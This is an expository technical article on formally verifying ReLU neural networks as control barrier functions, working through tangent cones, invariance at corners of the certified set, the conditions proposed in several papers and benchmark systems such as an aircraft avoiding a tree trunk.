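# Formal verification of ReLU neural networks used as control barrier functions

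## Control barrier functions, ReLU networks and what must be proved

A control barrier function (CBF) is used in control theory to keep a moving system away from dangerous states. It assigns a number to every state, and if that number starts at or above zero, some permitted control input can keep it there. Engineers have used CBFs in cruise control, walking robots and quadrotors. A good CBF is hard to write by hand, so researchers now often train a neural network, commonly a ReLU network, to serve as one. The trained network is only a candidate, because safety requires the CBF property at every state and training makes it likely only at the states in the training data. Formal verification uses a computer to try to prove that the candidate has the property everywhere, or to find a state where it fails.

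### An aircraft and a tree

Take a small unmanned aircraft flying at constant height and speed near a tree trunk. Three numbers make up its state x: the position coordinates x₁ and x₂, measured from the centre of the trunk, and the heading ψ. The autopilot controls one thing, the rate of turn u. With speed v the motion is

dx₁/dt = v sin ψ,  dx₂/dt = v cos ψ,  dψ/dt = u.

This is a case of the general form

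dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

where f(x) is the velocity the system has when the input is zero and g(x) converts the input into extra velocity. Control theorists call such a system control-affine, because at any given state the velocity is an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant). For the aircraft, f(x) = (v sin ψ, v cos ψ, 0) and g(x) = (0, 0, 1). Real actuators have limits, so u has to come from a set U of allowed inputs, say all turn rates between −1 and 1.

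The safe set C contains the states the designer allows. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) uses this aircraft as a test case with a trunk of radius 0.2, so C is the set where h(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 0.04 is at least zero.

An aircraft can be in C and already be unable to avoid the trunk. Suppose v = 1 and the turn rate is at most 1. The aircraft's tightest turn is then a circle of radius 1, centred directly to its side. That circle clears the trunk only if the two centres are at least 1.2 apart, so an aircraft pointed straight at the trunk must begin its turn at least √(1.2² − 1²) ≈ 0.66 from the trunk's centre. At a distance of 0.5, it is still in C but will crash whatever the autopilot does.

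The designer needs a certified set D, a smaller set inside C that the aircraft never has to leave. A set is *invariant* under a controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. D should be invariant under at least one controller that respects the input limits.

### The barrier inequality and the safety filter

A CBF describes D through a function b of the state: D is the set where b(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary is the set where b(x) = 0. Suppose for now that b is smooth. Its rate of change along the motion, the Lie derivative, is the gradient of b times the velocity:

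db/dt = ∇b(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u).

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the theory to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. For a system without inputs, D is invariant exactly when db/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary point, provided that the gradient of b is nowhere zero on the boundary. Without this proviso, a set can pass the test and not be invariant. Suppose the state is a single number x that moves left at speed 1, and b(x) = x³. At the boundary point x = 0 the gradient is zero, so db/dt = 0 and the test passes, but the state leaves D.

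The modern CBF condition covers the interior of D as well as its boundary. At every state x in D it requires

max over u in U of ∇b(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(b(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside D, where b is large, the inequality lets b fall quickly. Near the boundary it allows less, and at the boundary none at all. With α(b) = b, for instance, any input that satisfies the constraint gives db/dt ≥ −b, hence b(t) ≥ b(0)e⁻ᵗ, which never drops below zero. Earlier definitions required that b never decrease anywhere, and Ames and colleagues describe that as stronger than necessary. An aircraft far from the tree would be forbidden to come any closer.

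They also report a converse. If D is closed and bounded, the gradient does not vanish on its boundary, and some controller keeps D invariant, then b satisfies the inequality on D for some choice of α. A verifier therefore needs to check only the boundary. One that fixes α in advance and checks the inequality throughout D applies a stricter test, which a valid barrier can fail.

The inequality is useful in operation because it is linear in u. Let k(x) be the input that some other controller proposes, one designed for speed or comfort with no thought of trees. A *safety filter* replaces it with the nearest acceptable input:

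minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ∇b(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(b(x)) and u in U.

When the limits on U are also linear, this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second at this size. If the proposed input already satisfies the constraint, the filter does not change it. The aircraft has a single input, so the constraint is an upper or lower limit on the turn rate, and the filter clips the command to that limit. If b is not a CBF, the aircraft can reach a state where no allowed turn rate satisfies the constraint, and the program then has no solution.

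### A ReLU network worked by hand

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron computes max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The neuron is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. A ReLU network consists of layers of these neurons followed by a final weighted sum that outputs b(x).

Here is a network with two state variables and three neurons. The first layer computes r₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and r₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). The second layer has one neuron, r₃ = max(0, 3 − r₁ − r₂), and the output is b = r₃ − 1.

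Suppose all three neurons are on. Then r₁ = x₁ + x₂ and r₂ = x₁ − x₂, so r₃ = 3 − 2x₁ and b = 2 − 2x₁, an affine function. The states for which this holds are those with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 (neuron 1 on), x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 (neuron 2 on) and 3 − 2x₁ ≥ 0 (neuron 3 on). Three linear inequalities cut out a triangle with vertices (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5). The condition for the second-layer neuron is linear in x only because the state of the first layer was settled beforehand. The other cases work out the same way:

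| Neurons on | Where | b there | Gradient | Meets b = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ ≤ 1.5 | 2 − 2x₁ | (−2, 0) | yes |
| 1, 3 | 0 ≤ x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ | (−1, −1) | yes |
| 2, 3 | 0 ≤ x₁ − x₂ ≤ 3, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 − x₁ + x₂ | (−1, 1) | yes |
| 3 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2 | (0, 0) | no |
| 1 and 2; 1; or 2 | everywhere else | −1 | (0, 0) | no |

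An *activation pattern* lists which neurons are on and which are off. The states that share a pattern form a *linear region*, which is always a polyhedron (a set cut out by finitely many linear inequalities), and the network is affine on it. Three neurons allow 2³ = 8 patterns, but only seven occur here. The neurons cannot all be off, because r₃ equals 3 whenever r₁ and r₂ are zero. For a network of any size, the same argument applied one layer at a time shows that a pattern S fixes a vector w(S) and a number r(S) such that b(x) = w(S) · x + r(S) on its region, where w(S) is the gradient of b.

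Only three of the seven regions are *boundary regions*, meaning that they meet the set where b = 0. They contain the boundary of D, which has three straight pieces: a vertical segment from (1, −1) to (1, 1) and a slanting line from each end. At (1, 1), neuron 2 is at its switching point and the gradient of b jumps from (−2, 0) to (−1, −1). Such a point is called a *corner*. The smooth inequality is undefined there because b has no single gradient, so a candidate that passes on every straight piece can still fail at a corner.

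### The two proof obligations

A network b is a valid CBF for a given system, input set and safe set if two statements hold.

- **Containment:** D lies inside C. No state has b(x) ≥ 0 and h(x) < 0.
- **Invariance:** at every point on the boundary of D, some allowed input keeps the state in D.

Containment depends only on the network and the safe set, while invariance depends on the network and on f, g and U. Either can hold without the other. In the three-neuron example, D never extends past x₁ = 1, so containment holds if C is the set where x₁ ≤ 1.2. Suppose f = (1, 0) and g = (0, 1), so that the state drifts right at speed 1 and the input pushes it up or down. On the upper slanting piece, db/dt = −1 − u, so an input of −1 or less keeps b from decreasing. On the vertical segment, db/dt = −2 whatever the input, so invariance fails.

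That failure illustrates a general rule. Clark (2021), in *Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions*, shows that with a smooth b and no input limits, the only possible counterexample is a state where b = 0, the input has no effect on b (∇b · g = 0) and the drift carries b downwards (∇b · f < 0). Input limits make the condition harder to meet, because an input that pushes b the right way may not push hard enough. For the aircraft with turn rates between −1 and 1, take a boundary region on which b has gradient (w₁, w₂, w₃). The best available turn contributes |w₃|, so the requirement inside that region is

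v(w₁ sin ψ + w₂ cos ψ) + |w₃| ≥ 0 at every state with b = 0.

The network has become a set of constants. What remains difficult is the sine and cosine, and the number of regions.

Meeting both obligations does not guarantee that D is useful, because a network that is negative everywhere meets them with an empty D. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a third condition, that D contain a given set of starting states. Other researchers report the volume of D.

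Ren and colleagues also work on a different version of the invariance question. They start from a *closed-loop system*, dx/dt = f(x), in which f already includes the controller, and check whether db/dt ≥ 0 on the boundary. The CBF question is whether each boundary state has an allowed input that makes db/dt ≥ 0. A proof for one controller that respects the input limits also answers the CBF question, but if that controller fails, another might still succeed.

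Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-neuron network for the aircraft benchmark alongside a hand-designed steering law, then checked the pair with dReal, a solver for logical formulas over the real numbers. dReal rejected the barrier at the state (−0.20, 0, −0.73), where the aircraft is right beside the tree trunk and heading away from it. Flying straight on gives db/dt = 0.0095, which is acceptable, but the steering law turns the aircraft back towards the tree, and db/dt becomes −1.30. The fault lies with the steering law, which a safety filter would have overridden. The same barrier passed when they checked only whether a suitable input exists.

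### Why low training loss is not a proof

Training aims to meet both obligations by penalising violations at sampled states. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical loss. One term penalises low values of b at safe samples, two penalise high values at unsafe samples, and the last penalises safe samples at which even the best input violates the CBF inequality. An optimiser then adjusts the network's weights to reduce a weighted sum of these terms, each averaged over its samples.

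The loss covers only finitely many of the infinitely many states that the obligations cover. The *SEEV* paper (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training and verifying ReLU barriers together, explains that a verifier is needed because counterexamples can lie outside the training data. The problem is worst for invariance, which concerns the surface b = 0, because random samples almost never land exactly on that surface, let alone on a corner, and an average can stay small while a few samples violate the condition badly. The terms of the loss also conflict. The first term favours a positive b at every safe sample, even when the aircraft is 0.5 from the trunk and pointed at it, but a valid barrier has to be negative there. A valid barrier can therefore have a higher loss than an invalid one.

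Invalid candidates occur in practice. Ren and colleagues ran their verifier on 24 neural certificates for four closed-loop systems and proved that seven were invalid. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested two networks trained for only three and five passes through the data. Both failed the containment check because their certified sets overlapped the unsafe region. Two fully trained networks passed that check.

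### Why the older proof method does not carry over

A proof method based on sums of squares already existed for polynomial barriers. A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals p₁(x)² + … + pₘ(x)² for some polynomials pᵢ. Such a polynomial cannot be negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1². Finding such a decomposition of a given degree means solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem with efficient solvers.

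Clark restates both obligations as claims that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no solution. For invariance, the claim is that no state satisfies b = 0, ∇b · g = 0 and ∇b · f < 0 together. The Positivstellensatz, a theorem of algebraic geometry, states that such a system has no solution exactly when there is a polynomial identity of a certain form, built partly from sums of squares. A computer searches for such an identity, and finding one proves the obligation.

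All of this requires b, f, g and h to be polynomials. A ReLU is not a polynomial, because max(0, z) is zero for negative z and rises for positive z, while a polynomial that is zero on a half-line is zero everywhere. The gradient of b also does not exist at corners. One could apply the method region by region, since b is affine on each, but that requires a list of the regions, polynomial dynamics and a separate treatment of the corners. The aircraft's dynamics are not polynomial because they contain sine and cosine.

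Networks are still attractive without this machinery because they can give a larger D. On the aircraft benchmark, Zhang and colleagues compared a 32-neuron ReLU network with five sum-of-squares barriers of degree 2 to 10. The network's certified set had a volume of 37.76 (in square metres times degrees), against 31.36 for the best polynomial, which had degree 6. The network took 263 seconds to train, and that polynomial took 20 seconds to compute. The comparison covers only one system, and the polynomials depended on one simple hand-picked controller, so the size of the advantage may not hold elsewhere.

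### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts an invalid certificate, and *complete* if it accepts every valid one given enough time. Neither property is enough by itself, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Soundness is essential for safety. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown", and the engineer then has to retrain the network or use more computing time.

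*Exact* verification means testing a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for validity, so a violation disproves the certificate. Vertovec and colleagues instead test a condition that is only sufficient. They replace the terms of the CBF inequality with linear bounds that are easier to check. If the bounds satisfy the inequality, so does the network. If they do not, the bounds may just be too loose, so the program splits the set of states into smaller pieces and tries again.

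A verifier with an exact condition is complete only if its solver can decide whether the condition holds. Ren and colleagues note that when the dynamics are polynomial, the solver Z3 can prove or refute their exact condition, so verification is sound and complete. For dynamics with sines or exponentials they use dReal, which returns either that no counterexample exists or that one exists up to a small numerical error. The first result is a proof, but the second may be an artefact of the error, so they count dReal as sound only. Zhang and colleagues use the terms differently in *SEEV*, where they call dReal sound and complete.

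### Four recurring benchmarks

Most of the published running times for ReLU barriers come from a few test systems.

- **Darboux** (2 state variables, no input): dx₁/dt = x₂ + 2x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 2x₁² − x₂², on a square from −2 to 2, with the states where x₁ + x₂² ≤ 0 unsafe. Vertovec and colleagues cite a report that one standard polynomial method finds no barrier of degree below 6 for it.
- **Obstacle avoidance** (3 state variables, 1 input): the aircraft and the tree trunk. Both papers by Zhang and colleagues call ψ the yaw rate, but their equations use it as the heading.
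- **Spacecraft rendezvous** (6 state variables, 3 inputs): the position and velocity of a chaser satellite relative to a target, under linear equations of orbital motion, with a controller that has to keep the chaser at a suitable distance.
- **hi-ord8** (8 state variables, no input): a linear differential equation of eighth order, used to see how a method copes with dimension.

Darboux and hi-ord8 have no input, so the closed-loop question and the CBF question are the same for them. The existence of an input matters only in the other two systems.

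The two papers sometimes define problems with the same name differently. For the spacecraft, the 2023 paper limits every position and velocity coordinate to between −1.5 and 1.5, while *SEEV* lets positions range from −5 to 5 and velocities from −1 to 1. For hi-ord8, the papers give the unsafe ball different radii, 0.4 and about 1.7. In both versions as printed, that ball lies entirely outside the state space, which is a ball of radius 2 around the origin. Containment therefore holds for any network, and a running time on hi-ord8 measures little besides the time needed to check invariance in eight dimensions.

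## When a certified set with corners is invariant

The function b has no single gradient at a corner, but the general form of Nagumo's theorem uses only the shape of D. It compares the velocity at each boundary point with the directions in which a state can start moving without leaving D. For a ReLU network, linear inequalities describe those directions exactly. The inequalities that must hold at a corner depend on whether the controller is fixed or can still choose its input.

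### Nagumo's theorem in terms of directions

Let a state start at a point x of a closed set D and move in a straight line with velocity v. After a time t it is at x + tv. Write dist(x + tv, D) for its distance from the nearest point of D. The *Bouligand tangent cone* of D at x, which some authors call the contingent cone, is the set of velocities for which this distance becomes negligible compared with t:

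T_B(x) = { v : lim inf of dist(x + tv, D)/t = 0 as t → 0⁺ }.

The "lim inf" means that the ratio has to approach zero along some sequence of times that shrinks to zero. The cone contains every velocity at an interior point of D, so it restricts the velocity only on the boundary. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) describes the cone there, roughly, as the vectors that point from x into the set or are tangent to it.

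The limit in the definition matters for directions tangent to the boundary. Let D be the unit disc and x = (1, 0). A state that moves from x with velocity v = (0, 1) leaves the disc immediately, but its distance from the disc at time t is √(1 + t²) − 1, or about t²/2. Dividing by t gives about t/2, which goes to zero as t → 0, so v is in the cone. With v = (0.1, 1), the distance is about 0.1t and the ratio tends to 0.1, so this v is not in the cone.

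Nagumo's theorem, which dates from 1942, concerns a system dx/dt = f(x) with a continuous f. It is an equivalence between two statements:

- f(x) lies in T_B(x) at every boundary point x of D;
- from every state in D, at least one trajectory stays in D.

The theorem does not involve b, so it needs no condition on the gradient. The gradient test wrongly passes the earlier candidate b(x) = x³ with a state moving left at speed 1. There, D is the half-line x ≥ 0, and its cone at 0 contains only the velocities v ≥ 0. The state's velocity is −1, so the cone test correctly rejects the set.

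Keeping at least one trajectory in the set is weaker than invariance. Reynaud, Maghenem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nagumo Theorem For Constrained Differential Inclusions* that the two coincide when each starting state has only one trajectory. Continuity alone does not ensure this uniqueness. For example, let D be the half-line x ≤ 0 and let dx/dt = 2√|x|. At the boundary point 0 the velocity is zero, which is in the cone. One trajectory from 0 stays there forever, but another, x(t) = t², leaves D immediately. The usual way to exclude such cases is to assume that f is *locally Lipschitz*, meaning that near any given point, the difference between the velocities at two states is at most a constant times the distance between the states. The square root violates this at 0, where its slope is infinite.

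### A second, smaller cone

Proofs about corners also use the *Clarke tangent cone*. A velocity belongs to it only if it works from x and, in the limit, from all nearby points of D as well:

T_C(x) = { v : dist(x′ + tv, D)/t → 0 as t → 0⁺ and x′ → x within D }.

The two cones differ at an inward-pointing corner. Let D be the set of states with x₁ ≥ 0 or x₂ ≥ 0, which is the plane with one open quadrant removed. At the origin, the Bouligand cone is D itself, because a state can move in any direction except into the missing quadrant. For example, the cone contains v = (1, −1.5).

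The Clarke cone does not contain that velocity. If the state starts instead at x′ = (−2t, 0), a nearby point on the edge of D, then after time t it is at (−t, −1.5t), which is inside the missing quadrant and at distance t from D. The ratio of this distance to t is 1 however small t is. Near the origin, D has two edges. To stay in D, a velocity must have v₁ ≥ 0 at one edge and v₂ ≥ 0 at the other. The Clarke cone contains the velocities that meet both conditions, so it is a quarter of the plane, while the Bouligand cone is three quarters.

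Reynaud and colleagues state that the Clarke cone is always convex and that the Bouligand cone always contains it. The two cones are equal for a convex set, so a proof can use either one at an outward-pointing corner, such as the vertex of a square.

### A corner that fails although every region passes

Zhang and colleagues give an example in their 2023 paper of a candidate whose only fault is at its corners. The function is b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, so D is a diamond with vertices at distance 1 from the origin along each axis. Four ReLU neurons compute it exactly, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The safe set is the disc of radius 3, which contains the diamond, and the system is

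dx₁/dt = x₁ + u,  dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on u.

The linear regions are the four quadrants, and the gradient of b in each is one of (±1, ±1). The input acts on x₁ only, so it changes b at a rate of +u or −u in every region. Under Clark's rule for smooth barriers, a point can be a counterexample only if the input has no effect on b there, and there is no such point here. On each open edge of the diamond, a large enough input with the right sign keeps the state inside.

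At the top vertex (0, 1), the velocity is (u, 5). In the region on the right, b = 1 − x₁ − x₂ and db/dt = −u − 5, so b does not fall if u ≤ −5. In the region on the left, b = 1 + x₁ − x₂ and db/dt = u − 5, so b does not fall if u ≥ 5. Each condition can be met separately, but no u meets both.

Satisfying the inequality for only one region does not keep the state in the diamond. With u = −5 the inequality for the right-hand region holds, but the velocity is (−5, 5), which carries the state into the left-hand region. After a short time t the state is near (−5t, 1 + 5t), where b is about −10t. No other input keeps the state in the diamond either, because the state rises at speed 5 whatever u is and the diamond has no points above the vertex.

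Trajectories come close to this corner. Inside the diamond, x₁ is at most 1, so dx₂/dt is at least 5x₂ − 1. Once x₂ exceeds 1/5, this bound is positive, and x₂ keeps rising as long as the state stays in the diamond. A controller may keep the state away from the two upper edges, but the diamond narrows to the vertex, so a state that starts at x₂ = 0.3 has to leave within about 0.42 time units.

### The exact condition of Zhang and colleagues

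A correct test must account for where the state moves next. Zhang and colleagues therefore derive a condition requiring that, at each boundary point, at least one adjoining region has an allowed input that both keeps the state in that region and keeps b from decreasing there.

In symbols, let x be a boundary point. A neuron whose weighted sum is exactly zero at x is at its switching point, and one may count it as on or as off. Each consistent way of counting gives an activation pattern S whose linear region contains x. Within that region, let aⱼ(S) be the gradient of neuron j's weighted sum, and let w(S) be the gradient of b as before. The condition is that some such pattern S and some u in U give a velocity v = f(x) + g(x)u with

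- aⱼ(S) · v ≥ 0 for every switching neuron that S counts as on,
- aⱼ(S) · v ≤ 0 for every switching neuron that S counts as off,
- w(S) · v ≥ 0.

The inequalities on aⱼ(S) keep the motion in the region of S, and the inequality on w(S) keeps b from decreasing. If x is in the interior of a region, no neuron is switching, so only the smooth condition w(S) · v ≥ 0 remains. According to Zhang and colleagues, b is a valid CBF exactly when every boundary point passes this test and D lies inside C.

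The proof computes the Bouligand cone of D at x. Near x, D consists of finitely many pieces, one in each adjoining region, and the distance to D is the smallest of the distances to the pieces. A velocity is therefore in the cone of D exactly when it is in the cone of at least one piece. Each piece is a polyhedron, and any of its inequalities that holds strictly at x still holds after a small enough movement, so only the inequalities that hold with equality at x restrict the velocity. These are the inequalities of the switching neurons and the inequality b ≥ 0, which gives the list above. Nagumo's theorem then gives a condition for invariance in terms of the cone.

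At the top of the diamond, staying in the right-hand region requires u ≥ 0, and keeping b from decreasing there requires u ≤ −5. For the left-hand region, the requirements are u ≤ 0 and u ≥ 5. Neither pair has a solution, so the condition correctly rejects the corner.

The condition also changes the safety filter. At a state that belongs to several linear regions, the filter solves one quadratic program for each region, subject to that region's barrier inequality and the constraints that keep the motion in the region. It then applies the solution closest to the proposed input. In the SEEV paper, Zhang and colleagues use the same filter for the barriers they train.

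In their main text, Zhang and colleagues call the cone in the 2023 proof the Clarke tangent cone, while Ren and colleagues call it the Bouligand tangent cone. Ren and colleagues are right, because the definition in the 2023 paper's appendix holds x fixed and takes a lim inf over t, which is the Bouligand definition. The resulting formula is a union of cones, which can be non-convex, whereas a Clarke cone is always convex.

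### With a fixed controller, no separate test for corners

Ren and colleagues found that the corners need no separate treatment when the velocity at each state is already settled. The result is for closed-loop systems dx/dt = f(x) with a locally Lipschitz f. Their Theorem 2 covers any continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces. Under an assumption on the shape of D, which the last part of this section sets out, D is invariant if and only if

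wᵢ · f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point x of D that lies in Xᵢ,

for each linear region Xᵢ that contains a full piece of the boundary. Here wᵢ is the gradient of b on Xᵢ. Theorem 3 is the same result for a ReLU network, with activation patterns labelling the regions.

When the state has n variables, a "full piece" has dimension n − 1, so it is a segment in the plane or a patch of surface in three dimensions. A region does not count if it touches the boundary only at a point in the plane, or only along a line in three dimensions.

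The regions in the theorem are closed, so each includes its own edges. A corner between two regions belongs to both, so both regions' checks cover it, and the velocity f(x) must satisfy both inequalities there. Ren and colleagues show that the velocities satisfying all these inequalities at a corner form exactly the Clarke cone of D.

Over the whole boundary, this condition is no stricter than Nagumo's theorem, which requires only that the velocity lie in the larger Bouligand cone, because f is continuous. Suppose the velocity at a corner violates the inequality of region 1. By continuity, the velocity also violates it at nearby points on region 1's piece of the boundary. That piece is flat away from the corner, so the two cones are equal there and a violation means that the state leaves D. An invariant set therefore satisfies every region's inequality at its corners. Conversely, a velocity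 that satisfies all of them is in the Clarke cone, hence in the Bouligand cone, and Nagumo's theorem applies. Ren and colleagues take this equivalence from a textbook theorem, which states that for a locally Lipschitz f, the condition with either cone, imposed along the whole boundary, is necessary and sufficient for invariance.

For example, suppose D is the set with the missing quadrant and the velocity is (1, −1.5) everywhere. At the origin, this velocity is in the Bouligand cone, and a trajectory that starts there stays in D. But a trajectory that starts at (−0.1, 0) immediately enters the missing quadrant. The set fails both conditions, because the velocity violates the Clarke condition at the origin and the Bouligand condition at (−0.1, 0).

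Ren and colleagues' condition requires fewer checks than the earlier method. In the three-neuron network of the previous section, the boundary of D has three straight pieces and two corners. The newer condition requires three checks, one for each region, while the earlier method also requires one for each corner, for a total of five. Where k regions share a boundary point, the earlier algorithm lists every nonempty combination of them, which gives 2ᵏ − 1 cases, or 31 for five regions. The newer condition requires at most k checks. Finding the regions is a separate problem.

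Leaving out regions that merely touch the boundary also avoids rejecting valid barriers. Consider b(x) = x₂ + max(0, x₂ − |x₁|), which a small ReLU network can compute. It is negative below the horizontal axis, zero on it and positive above it, so D is the upper half-plane. If the state moves with velocity (1, 0), x₂ stays constant and D is invariant. But the wedge above the origin, where x₂ > |x₁|, contains two linear regions that meet the axis only at the origin. In the right-hand region, b = 2x₂ − x₁, and its gradient (−1, 2) gives db/dt = −1. A program that applied the inequality to every closed region touching the boundary would therefore reject this valid barrier.

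Ren and colleagues raise a related objection to the 2023 method. That method treats the interior of a region separately from its edges, and describing the interior takes strict inequalities, which standard optimisation software does not accept. Replacing "less than" with "at most" adds the edges back, which can cause false alarms like the one at the origin here. The resulting condition is sufficient but no longer exact, so a barrier that fails the check may still be valid.

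### With a free input, the corners matter again

The region-by-region check works because a single velocity must satisfy the condition for every region that meets at the corner and, by continuity, the velocity is nearly the same at nearby states. Neither holds when the controller can choose a different input at every state.

The aircraft from the previous section can get into this position. Suppose D consists of every state from which at least one of two maneuvers, a hard left turn or a hard right turn held indefinitely, misses the tree. An aircraft pointed straight at the trunk from 0.66 away is at a corner of D, where both turns only just clear the tree. It can turn either way, but it cannot fly straight on, which is the average of the two turns.

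A two-variable example makes the arithmetic easy. Let b(x) = max(x₁, x₂), so that D is once more the plane with the open quadrant of negative coordinates removed. A ReLU network can compute this b, since max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) and x₂ = max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂). Take

dx₁/dt = u,  dx₂/dt = −u − 0.5,  with u between −1 and 1.

Where x₁ ≥ x₂, b equals x₁ and db/dt = u, so b does not fall if u ≥ 0. Where x₂ ≥ x₁, b equals x₂ and db/dt = −u − 0.5, so b does not fall if u ≤ −0.5. Each condition is easy to meet on its own part of the boundary, but both apply at the origin, where no single input satisfies them.

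Yet a state that starts at the origin can remain in D. With u = 1 the velocity is (1, −1.5), so x₁ − x₂ grows at rate 2.5 and the state moves into the region where b = x₁. There b grows at rate 1. If the controller keeps applying u = 1, then x₁ = t and the state never leaves D. Holding u = −1 also works, through the other region. Only inputs strictly between −0.5 and 0 make both velocity components negative.

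This corner meets the condition of Zhang and colleagues, because all the condition's inequalities hold for the region where b = x₁ with the input u = 1. Their filter also handles the corner. Suppose another controller proposes u = −0.2. The program for the region where b = x₁ returns 0, the program for the other region returns −0.5, and the filter applies 0 because it is closer to −0.2. The state then slides down the vertical edge of D.

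Here are the possible tests side by side at the two corners:

| Test at the corner | Diamond at (0, 1) | max(x₁, x₂) at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Each region has some allowed input that keeps its b from falling | passes | passes |
| One allowed input does this for all regions | fails | fails |
| Some region has an allowed input that keeps the state in it and b from falling | fails | passes |
| Can an allowed input keep the state in D? | no | yes |

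Ren and colleagues' theorem could be extended to a free input by adding "for some u" to each region's inequality, but this would test the regions separately, which is too weak because it passes the diamond. Putting a single "for some u" in front of all the inequalities at a corner would require one input to satisfy them all, which is too strict because it rejects a set in which the state can stay.

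The two examples differ in how the pieces of b combine. Near the top of the diamond, b is the *minimum* of two affine functions, 1 − x₁ − x₂ and 1 + x₁ − x₂, so D is the intersection of two half-planes and the state must stay in both. At the origin of the other example, b is a *maximum*, so D is the union of two half-planes and the state only needs to stay in one. *Deterministic Non-Smooth Safety via Dual-Algebraic Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses this distinction to build a controller for barriers that combine several smooth functions by minimum and maximum. At a maximum, the controller enforces a single selected function, but the paper also gives an example in which enforcing a single gradient fails to guarantee invariance. A ReLU network can mix minima and maxima at the same corner, and choosing a region together with its constraints covers every such mixture.

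The strict test is still useful because it is sound. Whatever direction the state takes from a corner, it enters some adjoining region, and if b does not fall in any of them, the state stays in D. Zhang and colleagues recommend the test as a first check because it takes less computation. They also trained a network for the diamond's system and examined one of its corners, at (−0.19, 2.91), where four linear regions meet. In these regions, the input changes b at rates of −0.0455, −0.053, −0.025 and −0.033 per unit of u. All four rates are negative, so a sufficiently large negative input raises b in every region at once, even though the gradient of b jumps at the corner.

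Much of the theory of nonsmooth barriers uses the strict test in another notation. At a corner of a ReLU network, the *Clarke generalised gradient* is the set of all weighted averages of the adjoining regions' gradients. A velocity that satisfies the barrier inequality for every region's gradient also satisfies it for every average, and the converse holds because the gradients themselves are among the averages. *Nonconvex Obstacle Avoidance using Efficient Sampling-Based Distance Functions* (2025) requires the velocity to satisfy the inequality for every member of a set of generalised gradients. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) also uses Clarke gradients at the points where its barrier is not smooth. Requiring one input to satisfy the inequality for all these gradients guarantees safety but rejects max(x₁, x₂) for the system above.

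### What the theorems assume about D

Ren and colleagues assume that b = 0 exactly on the boundary of D and b > 0 exactly on its interior. They also require D to have a nonempty interior and to equal the closure of that interior, which rules out isolated points and other lower-dimensional parts that stick out from the set.

Replacing the constant 1 in the diamond example with 0 shows why. The function becomes b(x) = −|x₁| − |x₂|, and D shrinks to the origin. Each of the four linear regions touches D only there, so none contains a full piece of the boundary and the region-by-region condition holds trivially. But any nonzero velocity at the origin takes the state out of D.

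The opposite failure occurs with b(x) = |x₁|. D is the whole plane, which no trajectory can leave, but b is zero along the vertical axis. A program that finds the boundary by solving b = 0 would treat this axis as a boundary. It would require the horizontal velocity there to be at least zero for the region on the right and at most zero for the region on the left, so the velocity must be zero and the program would reject almost any system. Training does not rule out such shapes, so a verifier based on the theorem has to either check the assumption or rely on it unchecked.

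The Bouligand argument of Zhang and colleagues does not need this assumption on the shape, because the cone they compute is correct for a finite union of polyhedra even when some pieces are flat. However, the argument must use the actual boundary of D.

The benchmarks define their systems only on a box or a ball, so invariance is harder to establish when D reaches the edge of the state space. Reynaud and colleagues study systems whose trajectories exist only while the state remains in a given set, which here would be the box. If the boundary of D lies strictly inside that set, the classical theorem applies unchanged. If D touches the edge, checking only the boundary points in the set's interior is necessary but generally not sufficient. Reynaud and colleagues prove that this check becomes sufficient under three further assumptions about how the velocity behaves at the critical points of the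 edge and the angle at which the two boundaries cross.

### What they assume about the controller

Ren and colleagues' theorem requires f to be locally Lipschitz, so when f contains a controller, the controller normally has to be locally Lipschitz too. Zhang and colleagues define a controller as any function from states to allowed inputs, which is too broad for their claim that D is invariant under every controller that satisfies the condition at the boundary. The square-root example is a counterexample. Let dx/dt = u with u between −1 and 1, let D be x ≤ 0, and let the controller apply u = 2√|x|, capped at 1. This controller satisfies the condition at the only boundary point, x = 0, where u = 0, but the trajectory x(t) = t² leaves D.

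For max(x₁, x₂), no continuous controller can keep the state in D. The controller has to apply an input of at least 0 on the vertical edge just below the origin, and an input of −0.5 or less on the horizontal edge just to the left of it. If it were continuous, its input at the origin would have to meet both limits, which is impossible. Ren and colleagues' test therefore correctly rejects D for any locally Lipschitz controller. The barrier is valid in the sense that every boundary state has an allowed input that keeps the state in D, but only a discontinuous controller can apply those inputs along the whole boundary.

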